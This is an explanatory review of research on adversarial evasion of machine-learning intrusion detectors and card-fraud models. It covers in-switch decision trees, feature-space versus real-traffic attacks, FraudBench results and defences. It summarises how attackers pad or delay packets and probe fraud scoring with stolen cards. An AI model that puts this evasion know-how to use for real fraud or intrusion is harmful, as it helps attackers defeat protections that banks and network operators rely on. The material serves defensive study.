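A flow is a series of packets that share the same two IP addresses, two port numbers and protocol. In *P4-NIDS*, Chen, Layeghy and colleagues (2024) built flow summaries inside a network card. For each packet, the card hashes the addresses, port numbers and protocol to find the flow's record in memory, then updates the figures stored there, such as the packet count.

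Suppose a client sends four packets of 100, 500, 100 and 100 bytes over half a second, and the server replies with two packets of 1,000 and 600 bytes. The flow's record contains 4 forward packets, 800 forward bytes, a mean forward packet size of 200 bytes, 1,600 backward bytes, a duration of 0.5 seconds and a rate of 2,400/0.5 = 4,800 bytes per second. Public datasets for testing detectors often have about 80 such features per flow.

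### Trees inside switches

A detector on a separate machine may respond too late to stop the first packets of an attack. According to a survey by Singh, Acharya and Kwon (2025), *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security*, a model on the network's central controller adds a delay of 1 to 100 milliseconds or more. Models inside a switch have reached decisions in about 350 to 500 nanoseconds.

A programmable switch passes each packet through a fixed series of stages, each with tables that match some of the packet's values and trigger a simple action. Zhu, Chen and Kim (2025), in *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification*, put one layer of a decision tree in each stage. The stage's table matches on the feature to test and a code that records the path so far, then sets one more bit of the code (0 for left, 1 for right). After the last layer, another table converts the code into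 a class. The design supports trees with 60 features and 32 levels, but a large tree needs several switches because even the Tofino 2, a fast commercial switch, has fewer than two dozen stages and only tens of megabytes of memory.

The hardware is this limited because it must keep up with the traffic. As *NODE* (2026) explains, a packet can use a stage's memory only while it is in that stage, and sending it through the switch again reduces throughput. Switches have no native division or floating-point arithmetic, so even an average is awkward to compute. Singh and colleagues report that a neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units used all of a Tofino chip's resources, even with its weights reduced to single bits. Such networks also did worse than random forests on intrusion data, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 compared with 95 to 100.

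Flow records and the model share the switch's limited memory. *SpliDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2025) calculates that four registers per flow fill a stage of the older Tofino 1 at 65,000 flows. Earlier systems therefore used at most about six flow features, or only features of single packets. With single-packet features, F1 peaked at 41 to 59 on three datasets, roughly half of what models with all the features achieved. SpliDT divides the decision tree into subtrees that take turns using the same registers. This lets it use five times as many features in total, but each subtree processes only part of the flow. *FENIX* (2025) instead uses small trees in the switch to make a provisional decision until a neural network on a separate chip responds.

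A decision tree with few features gives an attacker fewer conditions to work around. For example, one branch of the tree in *P4-NIDS* flags a flow only if it has at most 45 incoming packets and meets several other conditions. Sending a 46th packet takes the flow out of that branch, although another branch may still flag it. An attacker can also target the memory by opening enough connections to fill the flow table.

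### What an attacker controls

Attackers control the size and timing of their own packets, so they can add padding, split a message into more packets or wait between packets. In the example above, delaying the last packet by half a second doubles the flow's duration and halves its rate to 2,400 bytes per second. The server's 1,600 bytes of replies don't change. An attacker can influence replies, for instance by requesting a larger file, but usually cannot set their size and timing directly. However, when an infected computer contacts a server run by the same attacker, the attacker controls both sides of the exchange.

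Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that most studies assume the attacker knows far too much. They describe an attacker by five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter either real traffic or only the computed features. The detector is one of the best-protected machines in a network, and an attacker who had broken into it would have little need for adversarial examples. It is much more realistic to assume that the attacker knows some of the features, because most detectors use similar ones.

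Attackers find it harder to get feedback from an intrusion detector than from a spam filter, which the spammers in the earlier example could test by sending messages to their own accounts. An intrusion detector usually reports to an administrator, and each test creates more suspicious traffic that other defences may detect. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. They also recognise that an attacker may get feedback by buying the same commercial product and testing it privately, or by noticing that a system automatically blocks some connections and not others. A switch that drops malicious flows immediately therefore reveals more to an attacker than a detector that only raises alerts.

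Tests with stronger attackers are still useful despite this critique. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands a weaker attacker who can make the same changes. But if the detector fails, the result may reveal little about the practical risk.

### Small changes to known attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) gives the attacker extensive feedback but limits which features can change. The main dataset is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of benign and attack traffic recorded over five days. Removing duplicates and a few flows with conflicting labels left 1,715,197 flows. The experiments covered six families of attack: single-source denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks.

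The four detectors were a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth 8, a small convolutional network and a small transformer. Zaro set each model's threshold to flag 1% of benign validation flows and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. All four detected at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks from families they had trained on.

The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly the sizes, counts and timing of forward packets, but also whole-flow figures such as bytes per second, which partly depend on the server. The other 40 features stayed fixed, including the protocol, all statistics on replies and the counts of TCP flags (control bits in packet headers). Zaro took the logarithm of each feature's magnitude and then standardised it, so ε limits the proportional change. An ε of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9,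 and an ε of 0.5 by about 5. Zaro regards the larger value as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

There were six perturbation procedures:

- Random changes of size ε served as a control.
- FGSM and PGD attacks, prepared on a surrogate neural network, counted as two procedures.
- PGD also ran directly on the two neural detectors.
- SimBA, a black-box search, tried moving one feature at a time up or down by ε and kept any change that lowered the score.
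- A search designed for trees tried values just above and below each threshold within reach.

For the two tree ensembles, Zaro also ran the exact mixed-integer search of Kantchelian and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of attack flows detected. The attack rows use the most successful of the six procedures, and the last row is the average over families missing from training.

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
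|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Known families, ε up to 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Known families, ε = 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| New families, unaltered | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network still detected 96.7% of attacks after random changes but only 18.7% after adversarial ones, so the direction of the changes caused the drop. At ε = 0.2, the exact search proved that no allowed change could evade the forest for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows, or XGBoost for practically all of them. The trees' resistance to the other methods was therefore not just due to weaknesses in those methods.

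The neural detectors have no such proof, and their real robustness may be lower than measured. SimBA, which uses only the model's output scores, outperformed the white-box PGD attack on both of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. The samples may explain part of the difference, because SimBA ran on fewer flows and a larger share of them came from rare attack families.

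### Flows that could not exist

A feature-space attack can produce a record that no real traffic would match. If the attacker doubles the example flow's duration to one second but leaves its rate at 4,800 bytes per second, the record is inconsistent, because the flow's 2,400 bytes over one second give a rate of 2,400 bytes per second.

Zaro checked eight such identities, all of which held for every unaltered test flow. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke each identity, depending on the attack and budget. The average was at least 74% even at ε = 0.05. Zaro repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under SimBA at ε = 0.5, this changed the convolutional network's detection rate from 18.7% to 20.7%, the transformer's from 66.7% to 65.6%, and the trees' by 0.1 points. At budgets up to 0.2, it raised the convolutional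 network's worst result from 90.9% to 94.3% and lowered the transformer's from 94.6% to 93.2%. The inconsistencies were very common but had little effect on the conclusions.

Another way to keep flows consistent is to alter only a few basic features and calculate the rest from them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with five features: the number of packets in each direction, the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. But its attacker can also alter the server's side of the flow.

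Consistent numbers don't guarantee that the attack still works or that real packets could produce them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks that alter real objects. They developed these mainly for software, but they also apply to traffic:

| Constraint | What it means for a network attack |
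|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can delay or pad packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | A password-guessing tool must still submit its guesses |
| Plausibility | The traffic should not look strange to an analyst |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The changes must survive steps such as filtering before classification |

Meeting these constraints often changes other features. Padding a packet to raise the maximum packet size also raises the mean, the total and the rate. An attacker who tries to change the features x by δ therefore gets x + δ + η. Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. These may help or hinder the attack, and the attacker often cannot calculate them in advance.

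They also prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. Zaro's exact search is therefore useful even though it can produce impossible flows. If no combination of features within the budget evades the detector, no real traffic within that budget can evade it either. The reverse doesn't hold, because an evasive combination may not correspond to any real traffic. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the budget, for example by sending packets ten times more slowly.

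Tests with real packets show that this gap can matter. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that one type of attack became less effective once the researchers saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back in. But *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that alters packets as it sends them and still evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. It predicts the features of the unfinished flow and uses those predictions to choose each change.

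### Attacks missing from training

Some researchers have used altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, which are scarce by definition. Zaro had planned to do the same, and left whole attack families out of training only to check the substitution. Altered attacks proved a poor substitute, since the models detected the new families at rates 24 to 72 percentage points lower, depending on the model (last row of the results table).

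The next table gives the detection rate for each family, in percent, when that family was missing from training.

| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnets | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
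| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

The last two rows are unreliable because they have only 221 and 32 test flows per seed. Even for port scans, how much of the new attack the forest detected depended on which flows were in the training sample. It detected more than 80% with two of the seeds and less than 26% with the other three.

A detector can be very robust to changes in known attacks and still miss new ones. Suppose benign flows in the training data have up to 200 packets per second, floods have at least 10,000, and the model flags any flow above 1,000. If an attacker halves the rate of a flood to 5,000, it is still far above the threshold, so the model is very robust to this change. But the model misses a password-guessing tool that sends ten packets per second, even if the attacker does nothing to evade detection.

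Robustness depends on the model's decisions close to known attacks, while detecting a new attack family depends on its decisions elsewhere, where the training data may contain no attacks. The wide gap between benign traffic and floods makes robustness easy to achieve, but it also lets the model separate the two without using the features that would reveal password guessing. DDoS was probably an exception because it resembles the DoS attacks that were still in the training data.

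The two tree ensembles were equally robust at budgets up to 0.2, but the forest detected almost twice as many attacks from new families. Both ensembles were more robust than the neural networks and also detected more of these new attacks, though four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

A detector can score well on one metric and still miss most attacks. When port scans were missing from training, XGBoost scored a random port scan above a random benign flow 94.9% of the time, but it detected only 9.7% of port scans at the chosen threshold. Most port scans scored higher than ordinary traffic but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of benign flows. Detectors trained only on benign traffic also missed most attacks. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, detected 10.5% of attacks on average, and a small neural network detected 4.6%.

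The result held in two further tests. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of each family's traffic and tested on the later part, the gap was 29 points for the forest and about 61 for each of the other two models. On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, the forest detected 83.3% of attacks from new families (a gap of 17 points), XGBoost 71.0% (28 points) and the convolutional network 28.5% (68 points).

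The near-perfect results on known families are probably too optimistic, because random splits can put almost identical flows from the same attack in both training and test data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) avoids this by holding out a whole attack campaign at a time.

### Random search against trees

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, judged trees much less favourably. They tested random forests and XGBoost on three network datasets and one dataset of phishing web addresses. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.30, with ε measured in standard deviations of each feature.

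They compared several black-box attacks, including two that see the model's numerical output. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time by a small amount h:

gⱼ = (L(x + heⱼ) − L(x))/h,

where L is the loss and eⱼ stands for a change of 1 in feature j alone. Suppose the nearest threshold on a feature is 0.2 away and h is 0.01. The tree ensemble gives exactly the same output before and after the change, so the estimated gradient is zero. If this happens for nearly every feature, the attack has no useful direction to follow.

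Square Attack makes larger random changes to the input and keeps those that increase the loss, without estimating a gradient. A change of 0.3 crosses the threshold that a change of 0.01 did not reach. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered inputs and the robustness index under each attack.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered | ZOO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
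| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (network) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (network) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 |

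On the phishing data, XGBoost seemed almost unaffected when attacked with ZOO, with an index of 0.980, but random search lowered the index to 0.362. In a separate test on the same data, raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index unchanged at 0.920. ZOO worked better against forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to the smoother score produced by averaging many trees.

Analysts often use SHAP values, which divide a model's score among its features, to understand an alert. The ZOO attack shifted these values considerably even when XGBoost's decisions stayed the same, so an analyst could get a misleading explanation of a correct alert.

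Retraining on inputs altered by Square Attack raised XGBoost's index on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755 in one test. The gains on UNSW-NB15 were smaller, at 0.156 for the forest and 0.075 for XGBoost. Retraining lowered the forest's index on the phishing data by 0.049.

### Why the verdicts on trees differ

Zaro's trees withstood nearly every attack, while those of Rajhans and Khawarey lost more than half their average accuracy on all three network datasets. The results differ because the two studies addressed different questions. A weak attack doesn't explain Zaro's result, since the exact search would have found evasions that the other methods missed, and Square Attack's successes were real changes in the models' decisions.

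Rajhans and Khawarey let every feature change in their tests, including those that describe the server's replies, and enforced no consistency between features. In UNSW-NB15, even the protocol, which they had converted to a number, could move by a fraction of a standard deviation. Zaro suspects that the trees in the CIC-IDS2017 experiments held up because many of their splits use features that the attacker could not change, but did not test this. Freezing a single feature had a large effect even in the linear example at the start.

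The budgets also differ more than their ε values do. Suppose a typical flow has 800 bytes, but a few huge downloads raise the standard deviation to a million bytes. In Rajhans and Khawarey's tests, ε = 0.3 would let the attacker add 300,000 bytes to the flow, or subtract 300,000 and leave it with a negative size. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, ε = 0.2 would limit the same flow to roughly 1,500 bytes.

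Rajhans and Khawarey also altered benign inputs to make the models misclassify them. Their samples of NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021 were half benign and half malicious. If only malicious flows could change, a model that missed every attack would still have an accuracy of about 0.5. All four indices on these datasets are below that, so the attack must also have caused false alarms. An accuracy of 0.46 is compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 92%, so one can't tell from the index how many attacks got through. False alarms are a problem, but an outside attacker can't normally alter other people's traffic to cause them.

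The detection threshold probably matters less. Zaro's detectors flagged 1% of benign flows. An accuracy of 99.8% on a balanced sample means a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%, so Rajhans and Khawarey's models on those datasets probably had a higher threshold for flagging a flow, which would have made them somewhat easier to evade.

Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes. A direct test would run the same attacks on Zaro's trained trees with all 82 features free to change, then freeze one group of features at a time. Neither study sent altered packets through a live detector or tested the much smaller trees that fit in a switch.

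Other results for trees also depend heavily on the set-up. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that attacks using only the model's decisions succeeded about 96% of the time against both XGBoost and random forests on general tabular data. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell to 27% under FGSM at ε = 0.01, while a convolutional network kept 96%. A forest has no useful gradient for FGSM to follow, so this comparison depends on how the researchers adapted the attack.

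If Zaro's explanation is right, the trees are robust because the attacker cannot control the server's replies. They would be much less robust when an infected computer connects to the attacker's own server, because the attacker can then change packet sizes and timing on both sides to resemble ordinary traffic.

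## Payment-fraud models

A fraudster with a stolen card is in a similar position to a network attacker who cannot change a server's replies. The fraudster chooses the amount, merchant and time of each purchase, but the bank compares these with a payment history that the fraudster usually can't see or alter.

### A payment and its score

A bank's software scores each card payment before approving it. The model is often a set of gradient-boosted trees and works alongside hand-written rules. Investigators see only the few most suspicious payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes raw features, such as the amount and the merchant's country, from aggregated features, which summarise earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. If a card's average payment is 30 euros, a purchase of 300 euros is ten times the average, but a fraudster who doesn't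 know the average can't tell which amount would look normal.

A bank often learns that it approved a fraudulent payment only when the cardholder disputes the charge, which can be weeks later. If most disputes arrive within six weeks, a model retrained today has reliable labels only for payments older than that. Fraudulent payments that use a trick discovered last month are mostly labeled legitimate in the training data. The bank may never find out whether the payments it declined were fraudulent.

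The fraudster, by contrast, learns the bank's decision at once. But every test is also a real attempt at fraud, and a declined payment may get the card blocked. A fraudster would run out of cards long before matching the thousands of test messages that Lowd and Meek's spammers could send. Earlier attacks on bank models avoided this problem by assuming that the fraudster had put malware on the victim's device and could read the payment history. Lunghi and colleagues consider such access much harder to get than a stolen card.

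The attack by Lunghi and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. For each stolen card, the program takes the features it knows and draws the ones it can choose, such as the amount, from a probability distribution. An approved payment earns a reward of 1 and a declined one earns 0. The program then shifts the distribution towards choices that worked, while still trying some new ones. They report that the attack was effective against two fraud detectors on three datasets, without knowledge of the detectors' weights or the cards' histories.

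### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

A widely used public dataset contains 284,807 card payments made in Europe over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. A model that approved everything would be right 99.83% of the time. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression on this data and attacked it with FGSM. Its recall, the share of frauds it detected, fell from 92% to 56%, but its accuracy stayed at 99%. The test set had about 57,000 payments, so missing 36 more frauds lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

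A more useful measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The curve shows how precision changes as the bank lowers its threshold and recall rises. The area is roughly the average of the precision measured at each fraud, going down the list of payments ranked by score. For example, if three frauds rank 1st, 3rd and 10th, the precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average is 0.66.

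A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking has a PR-AUC of about the fraud rate in the data, which is 0.0017 here. Scores from datasets with different fraud rates are therefore not comparable. PR-AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a bank still needs to know the recall at the threshold it uses.

### FraudBench

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's measured robustness depends on the rules of the test. It uses four public datasets, one of which concerns loan defaults rather than fraud. The table gives the PR-AUC of a small neural network with two hidden layers, before and after an attack that ignores all rules about valid records.

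| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | No attack | Unconstrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 |

Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. That left only about ten frauds in the European test set, and its scores varied widely between the three random seeds. The loan model was weak even without an attack, since a random ranking would score about 0.20. The worst possible ranking would score about 0.11, so the attack almost completely reversed the model's ranking.

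The other two models were XGBoost and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of XGBoost, the neural network and logistic regression. The main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data. It took ten steps and could change each feature by up to 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features.

Zeng and colleagues compared three protocols:

- The attack is unconstrained, and every changed prediction counts.
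- The attack is the same, but a filter afterwards discards any record that breaks the dataset's rules.
- The attack repairs the record after every step so that it obeys the main rules. In a stricter version, a mask also freezes all the fields that the attacker cannot change.

The loan data show what a rule looks like. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the other terms:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

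where L is the amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the instalment alone, no lender could have issued that loan, and a simple check would reject the record. The repair step replaces the instalment with the correct figure, 315.54, and the attack continues from there.

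### Valid records and fields out of reach

The next table gives the number of successful attacks on the neural network that produced a valid record, averaged over the three seeds.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Repaired during the attack | Repaired, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The 3.7 on the filtered loan data mainly reflects how rarely the attack produced valid loans, though it made the model look almost immune. An attack that changes each field separately will almost never satisfy the instalment formula. Adding the repair step made the attack succeed hundreds of times more often with the same budget.

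The mask had opposite effects on the loan and IEEE-CIS data because it prevents changes that would make a record invalid but also removes changes that would help the attacker. On the loan data, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions both with and without the mask, a total found by dividing the number of valid successes by the share of successes that were valid. The repair step fixed the instalment but could leave other rules broken, such as the one that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. Without the mask, 27% of the successful attacks broke some rule. With it, none did, and the fields that a borrower can influence, such as income and loan amount, were still enough to change the predictions.

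On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut the number of changed predictions from about 198 to 4.3. The model relied mostly on fields that the payment platform sets, so a fraudster without access to them could do very little. PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. A record can be valid even if an attacker could not produce it, so a test needs to check both.

Any changed prediction counts as a success, even if the model now predicts that a good loan will default, so 2,832.3 is not the number of bad loans that a lender would approve. The attacker in these tests could probably never change a category, such as the type of merchant, whereas a real fraudster can shop somewhere else. The encoding gives each category its own column, with 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. If these columns are not rescaled, a budget of 0.1 can change them to 0.9 and 0.1 at most, and the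 repair step then restores the original category.

This may also explain the Sparkov results. Sparkov's 11 original fields become 75 columns, and an unconstrained attack can shift all of them slightly, which adds up like small changes to many pixels. When the attack had to keep the categories valid, PR-AUC was 0.440 instead of 0.005. Most of the apparent weakness came from impossible payments, such as one made partly in one state and partly in another.

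### XGBoost under two black-box attacks

The constraint-aware attack uses gradients, and Zeng and colleagues ran it only on the neural network. FraudBench therefore doesn't show how well XGBoost, a much more common choice for fraud detection, would withstand an attacker who keeps records valid. The evidence on XGBoost comes from black-box attacks that ignored the rules, mainly Square Attack, the random search that was so effective against trees in the network tests. The table gives PR-AUC under Square Attack, followed by the number of changed predictions, counting both valid and invalid altered records.

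| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.651 / 0.0 | 0.774 / 0.7 | 0.728 / 0.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 192.0 | 0.037 / 109.3 | 0.063 / 213.7 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.121 / 2,797.3 | 0.179 / 290.3 | 0.139 / 2,836.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 163.0 | 0.109 / 102.7 | 0.074 / 76.3 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC of the three models, no better than a random ranking, yet it had the fewest changed predictions. On the loan data, the attack changed about a tenth as many of XGBoost's predictions as of the neural network's. However, most of the altered records were invalid. Against XGBoost, only 24% of the altered loans and 3% of the altered IEEE-CIS payments were valid. Without a mask, the attack may also have changed fields that no borrower or fraudster controls.

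Filtering out the invalid records changed the ranking of the models. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost went from last place to first, with a PR-AUC of 0.548. On the loan data, the ensemble overtook XGBoost, 0.367 to 0.360. These higher scores are not evidence of robustness, because the filter removed most of the attacks. A bank that chose its model by such a test could pick a different one depending on whether the test filtered out invalid records.

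Zeng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on XGBoost as a partial check. This attack sees only the model's decisions. On the European payments, PR-AUC was 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. On the other two datasets tested, the attacks gave similar results: 0.060 and 0.037 on IEEE-CIS, and 0.185 and 0.179 on the loans. (HopSkipJump ran with two seeds on IEEE-CIS and only one on the loans.)

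HopSkipJump and Square Attack may have had different budgets, so the large gap between them on the European data doesn't show that HopSkipJump is the stronger attack. FraudBench limited Square Attack to 0.1 per feature but gives no limit for HopSkipJump. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which do as much damage as possible within a budget, from unbounded ones, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. HopSkipJump is normally unbounded. An unbounded attack can nearly always succeed by moving far enough, so the informative result is the size of the change, which FraudBench doesn't report for HopSkipJump.

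### Defences for the neural network

Zeng and colleagues tested two defences against the attack with repair and mask. One was adversarial training, and the other clipped any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
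| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

The hardened loan model scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary one did without an attack (0.308). This is encouraging, but the model was trained and tested on closely related attacks, and a different attack might be more effective. Clipping did not help on any of the three datasets. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes a value past the limit, and clipping removes information about genuinely unusual payments.

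Adversarial training of this kind needs gradients, so it can't be applied directly to XGBoost. The closest counterpart for trees is cost-aware splitting, which FraudBench does not test.

### Transfer from a simpler model

A fraudster may be able to train a surrogate model instead of testing cards one by one. Fok and colleagues gave a random forest the 36 frauds that had evaded their logistic regression after the FGSM attack. The forest missed 34 of them (94%), although it had detected 95% of unaltered frauds.

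This rate is high, but the set-up helped the attacker. Both models had the same training data, which a real fraudster would struggle to get. The attack also moved every feature by 2.2, taking one principal component, for example, from −0.06 to 2.14. Of the 30 features, 28 are principal components, which are anonymised combinations of the original fields that a fraudster cannot set directly. Fok and colleagues did not check whether any real payment could produce the altered values.

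Recall also stopped falling at 56%, however large the change. The paper suggests that FGSM had reached its maximum effect. This plateau can't be real robustness, because a larger step against a linear model's weights always lowers its score further. The gradient had probably shrunk to zero for frauds the model was very sure of, as with Biggio and colleagues' neural network, so the attack left them unchanged.

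An older test, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), came closer to a live system. It also gave the attacker the training data and a surrogate model, then submitted the altered payments to a fraud detector in commercial use. The attacks succeeded 13.6% of the time, far below 94%, but that rate could still be profitable for someone with many stolen cards.

### Learning the rules from data

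The instalment formula was available because lenders publish how they calculate repayments. Many datasets come without a list of such rules, so *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used methods from database research to find them automatically. It looked for denial constraints, which are conditions that should not occur together. In a bank's marketing data, for instance, a customer the bank had never contacted before cannot have a recorded response to an earlier campaign.

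CaFA first attacks the model while changing as few features as possible, then uses a logic solver to repair any broken constraints. On the marketing data, 5,000 learned constraints accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of records deliberately made invalid. A tester who relies on learned constraints will therefore accept some impossible attacks and reject some possible ones. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns constraints from data and looks for a single change that works on many records, including loan applications.

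Ben-Tov and colleagues tried their attacks on 11 real phishing pages by editing them by hand, and succeeded with up to about 55% of them. In this test, the learned constraints worked no better than changing few features, because they missed subtle relations such as those between different proportions of links. All the models were neural networks, and none of the data concerned payment fraud.

### What counts as unnoticeable

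An unnoticeable change to a row of numbers is hard to define. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models. Of these, 44 considered whether the altered records were valid, but only 11 considered whether they would look plausible to an expert, and only 6 whether they kept their original meaning. For example, changing a loan applicant's status from employed to unemployed alters just one field, but it changes the actual risk to the lender.

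Lunghi and colleagues argue that fraudsters don't need to be unnoticeable, since no person looks at most payments. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* made its attacks hard for human operators to spot. The two positions are compatible because an operator sees a payment only if the system sends it for review. A payment that scores well below the review threshold can look as odd as the fraudster likes, but one just below the approval threshold may also need to pass a human check.

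Automatic checks can also detect unusual records. *TabAttackBench* (He et al.) measures four properties: how far the attack moved a record, how many features it changed, whether the result is a statistical outlier, and whether the attack changed features that normally vary little. On census data, nearly every record altered by FGSM or PGD was an outlier. DeepFool, which looks for a small Euclidean distance, produced outliers in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model.

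*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if it fools the model and the altered record is not an outlier. On a phishing dataset, FGSM fooled a neural network 94.6% of the time, but every altered record was an outlier, so its success rate was zero. The paper's own attack had a success rate of 80.6%. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and reconstructs it, and alters the compressed version so that the reconstructed record stays close to real data. The paper used the same autoencoder to identify outliers, which probably favoured the new attack. On a set of only 1,000 German credit records, too few to train the autoencoder well, the new attack's success rate was 9.4%, compared with 70.4% for PGD.

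An outlier test is useful for payments only if it raises few enough false alarms for the bank to act on it. Cardholders make unusual purchases all the time, and blocking all of them would stop far more legitimate payments than most banks would accept.

### Advice from a bank

A guide by Felipe Almeida on the engineering blog of Nubank, a digital bank, describes how to protect real-time models. It gives no measured results but covers problems that the benchmarks leave out. Almeida assumes that people will eventually game any model that affects them, and recommends frequent retraining as the only sustainable defence. For payments, labels arrive late, which limits how quickly retraining can work.

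Almeida also recommends making trial and error slower and harder. A bank can limit how often a customer may apply, or delay announcing its decision by some hours. A delay suits a mortgage application, but a shop needs an answer while the customer is at the checkout. Limits on repeated attempts are more practical for shops, though a fraudster with many cards can spread the attempts among them.

Some of the advice is for the bank to drop features that users can manipulate, replace them with older information from a trusted source, or group their values into broad bands. With bands of 100 euros, lowering a payment from 480 to 420 euros does not change the score, but lowering one from 505 to 495 still does, so the protection weakens once a fraudster finds out where the bands begin.

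Almeida suggests monitoring decisions as well as scores to detect attacks before the labels arrive. For example, an alert could go off when the rate of declined card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the rate a week earlier. If a bank normally declines 2,000 payments in that time and the total number of payments is unchanged, the alert goes off when it declines fewer than 1,600. A fraudster who gets 100 extra payments approved would not trigger it. Tracking groups such as online purchases separately makes a small attack easier to detect.

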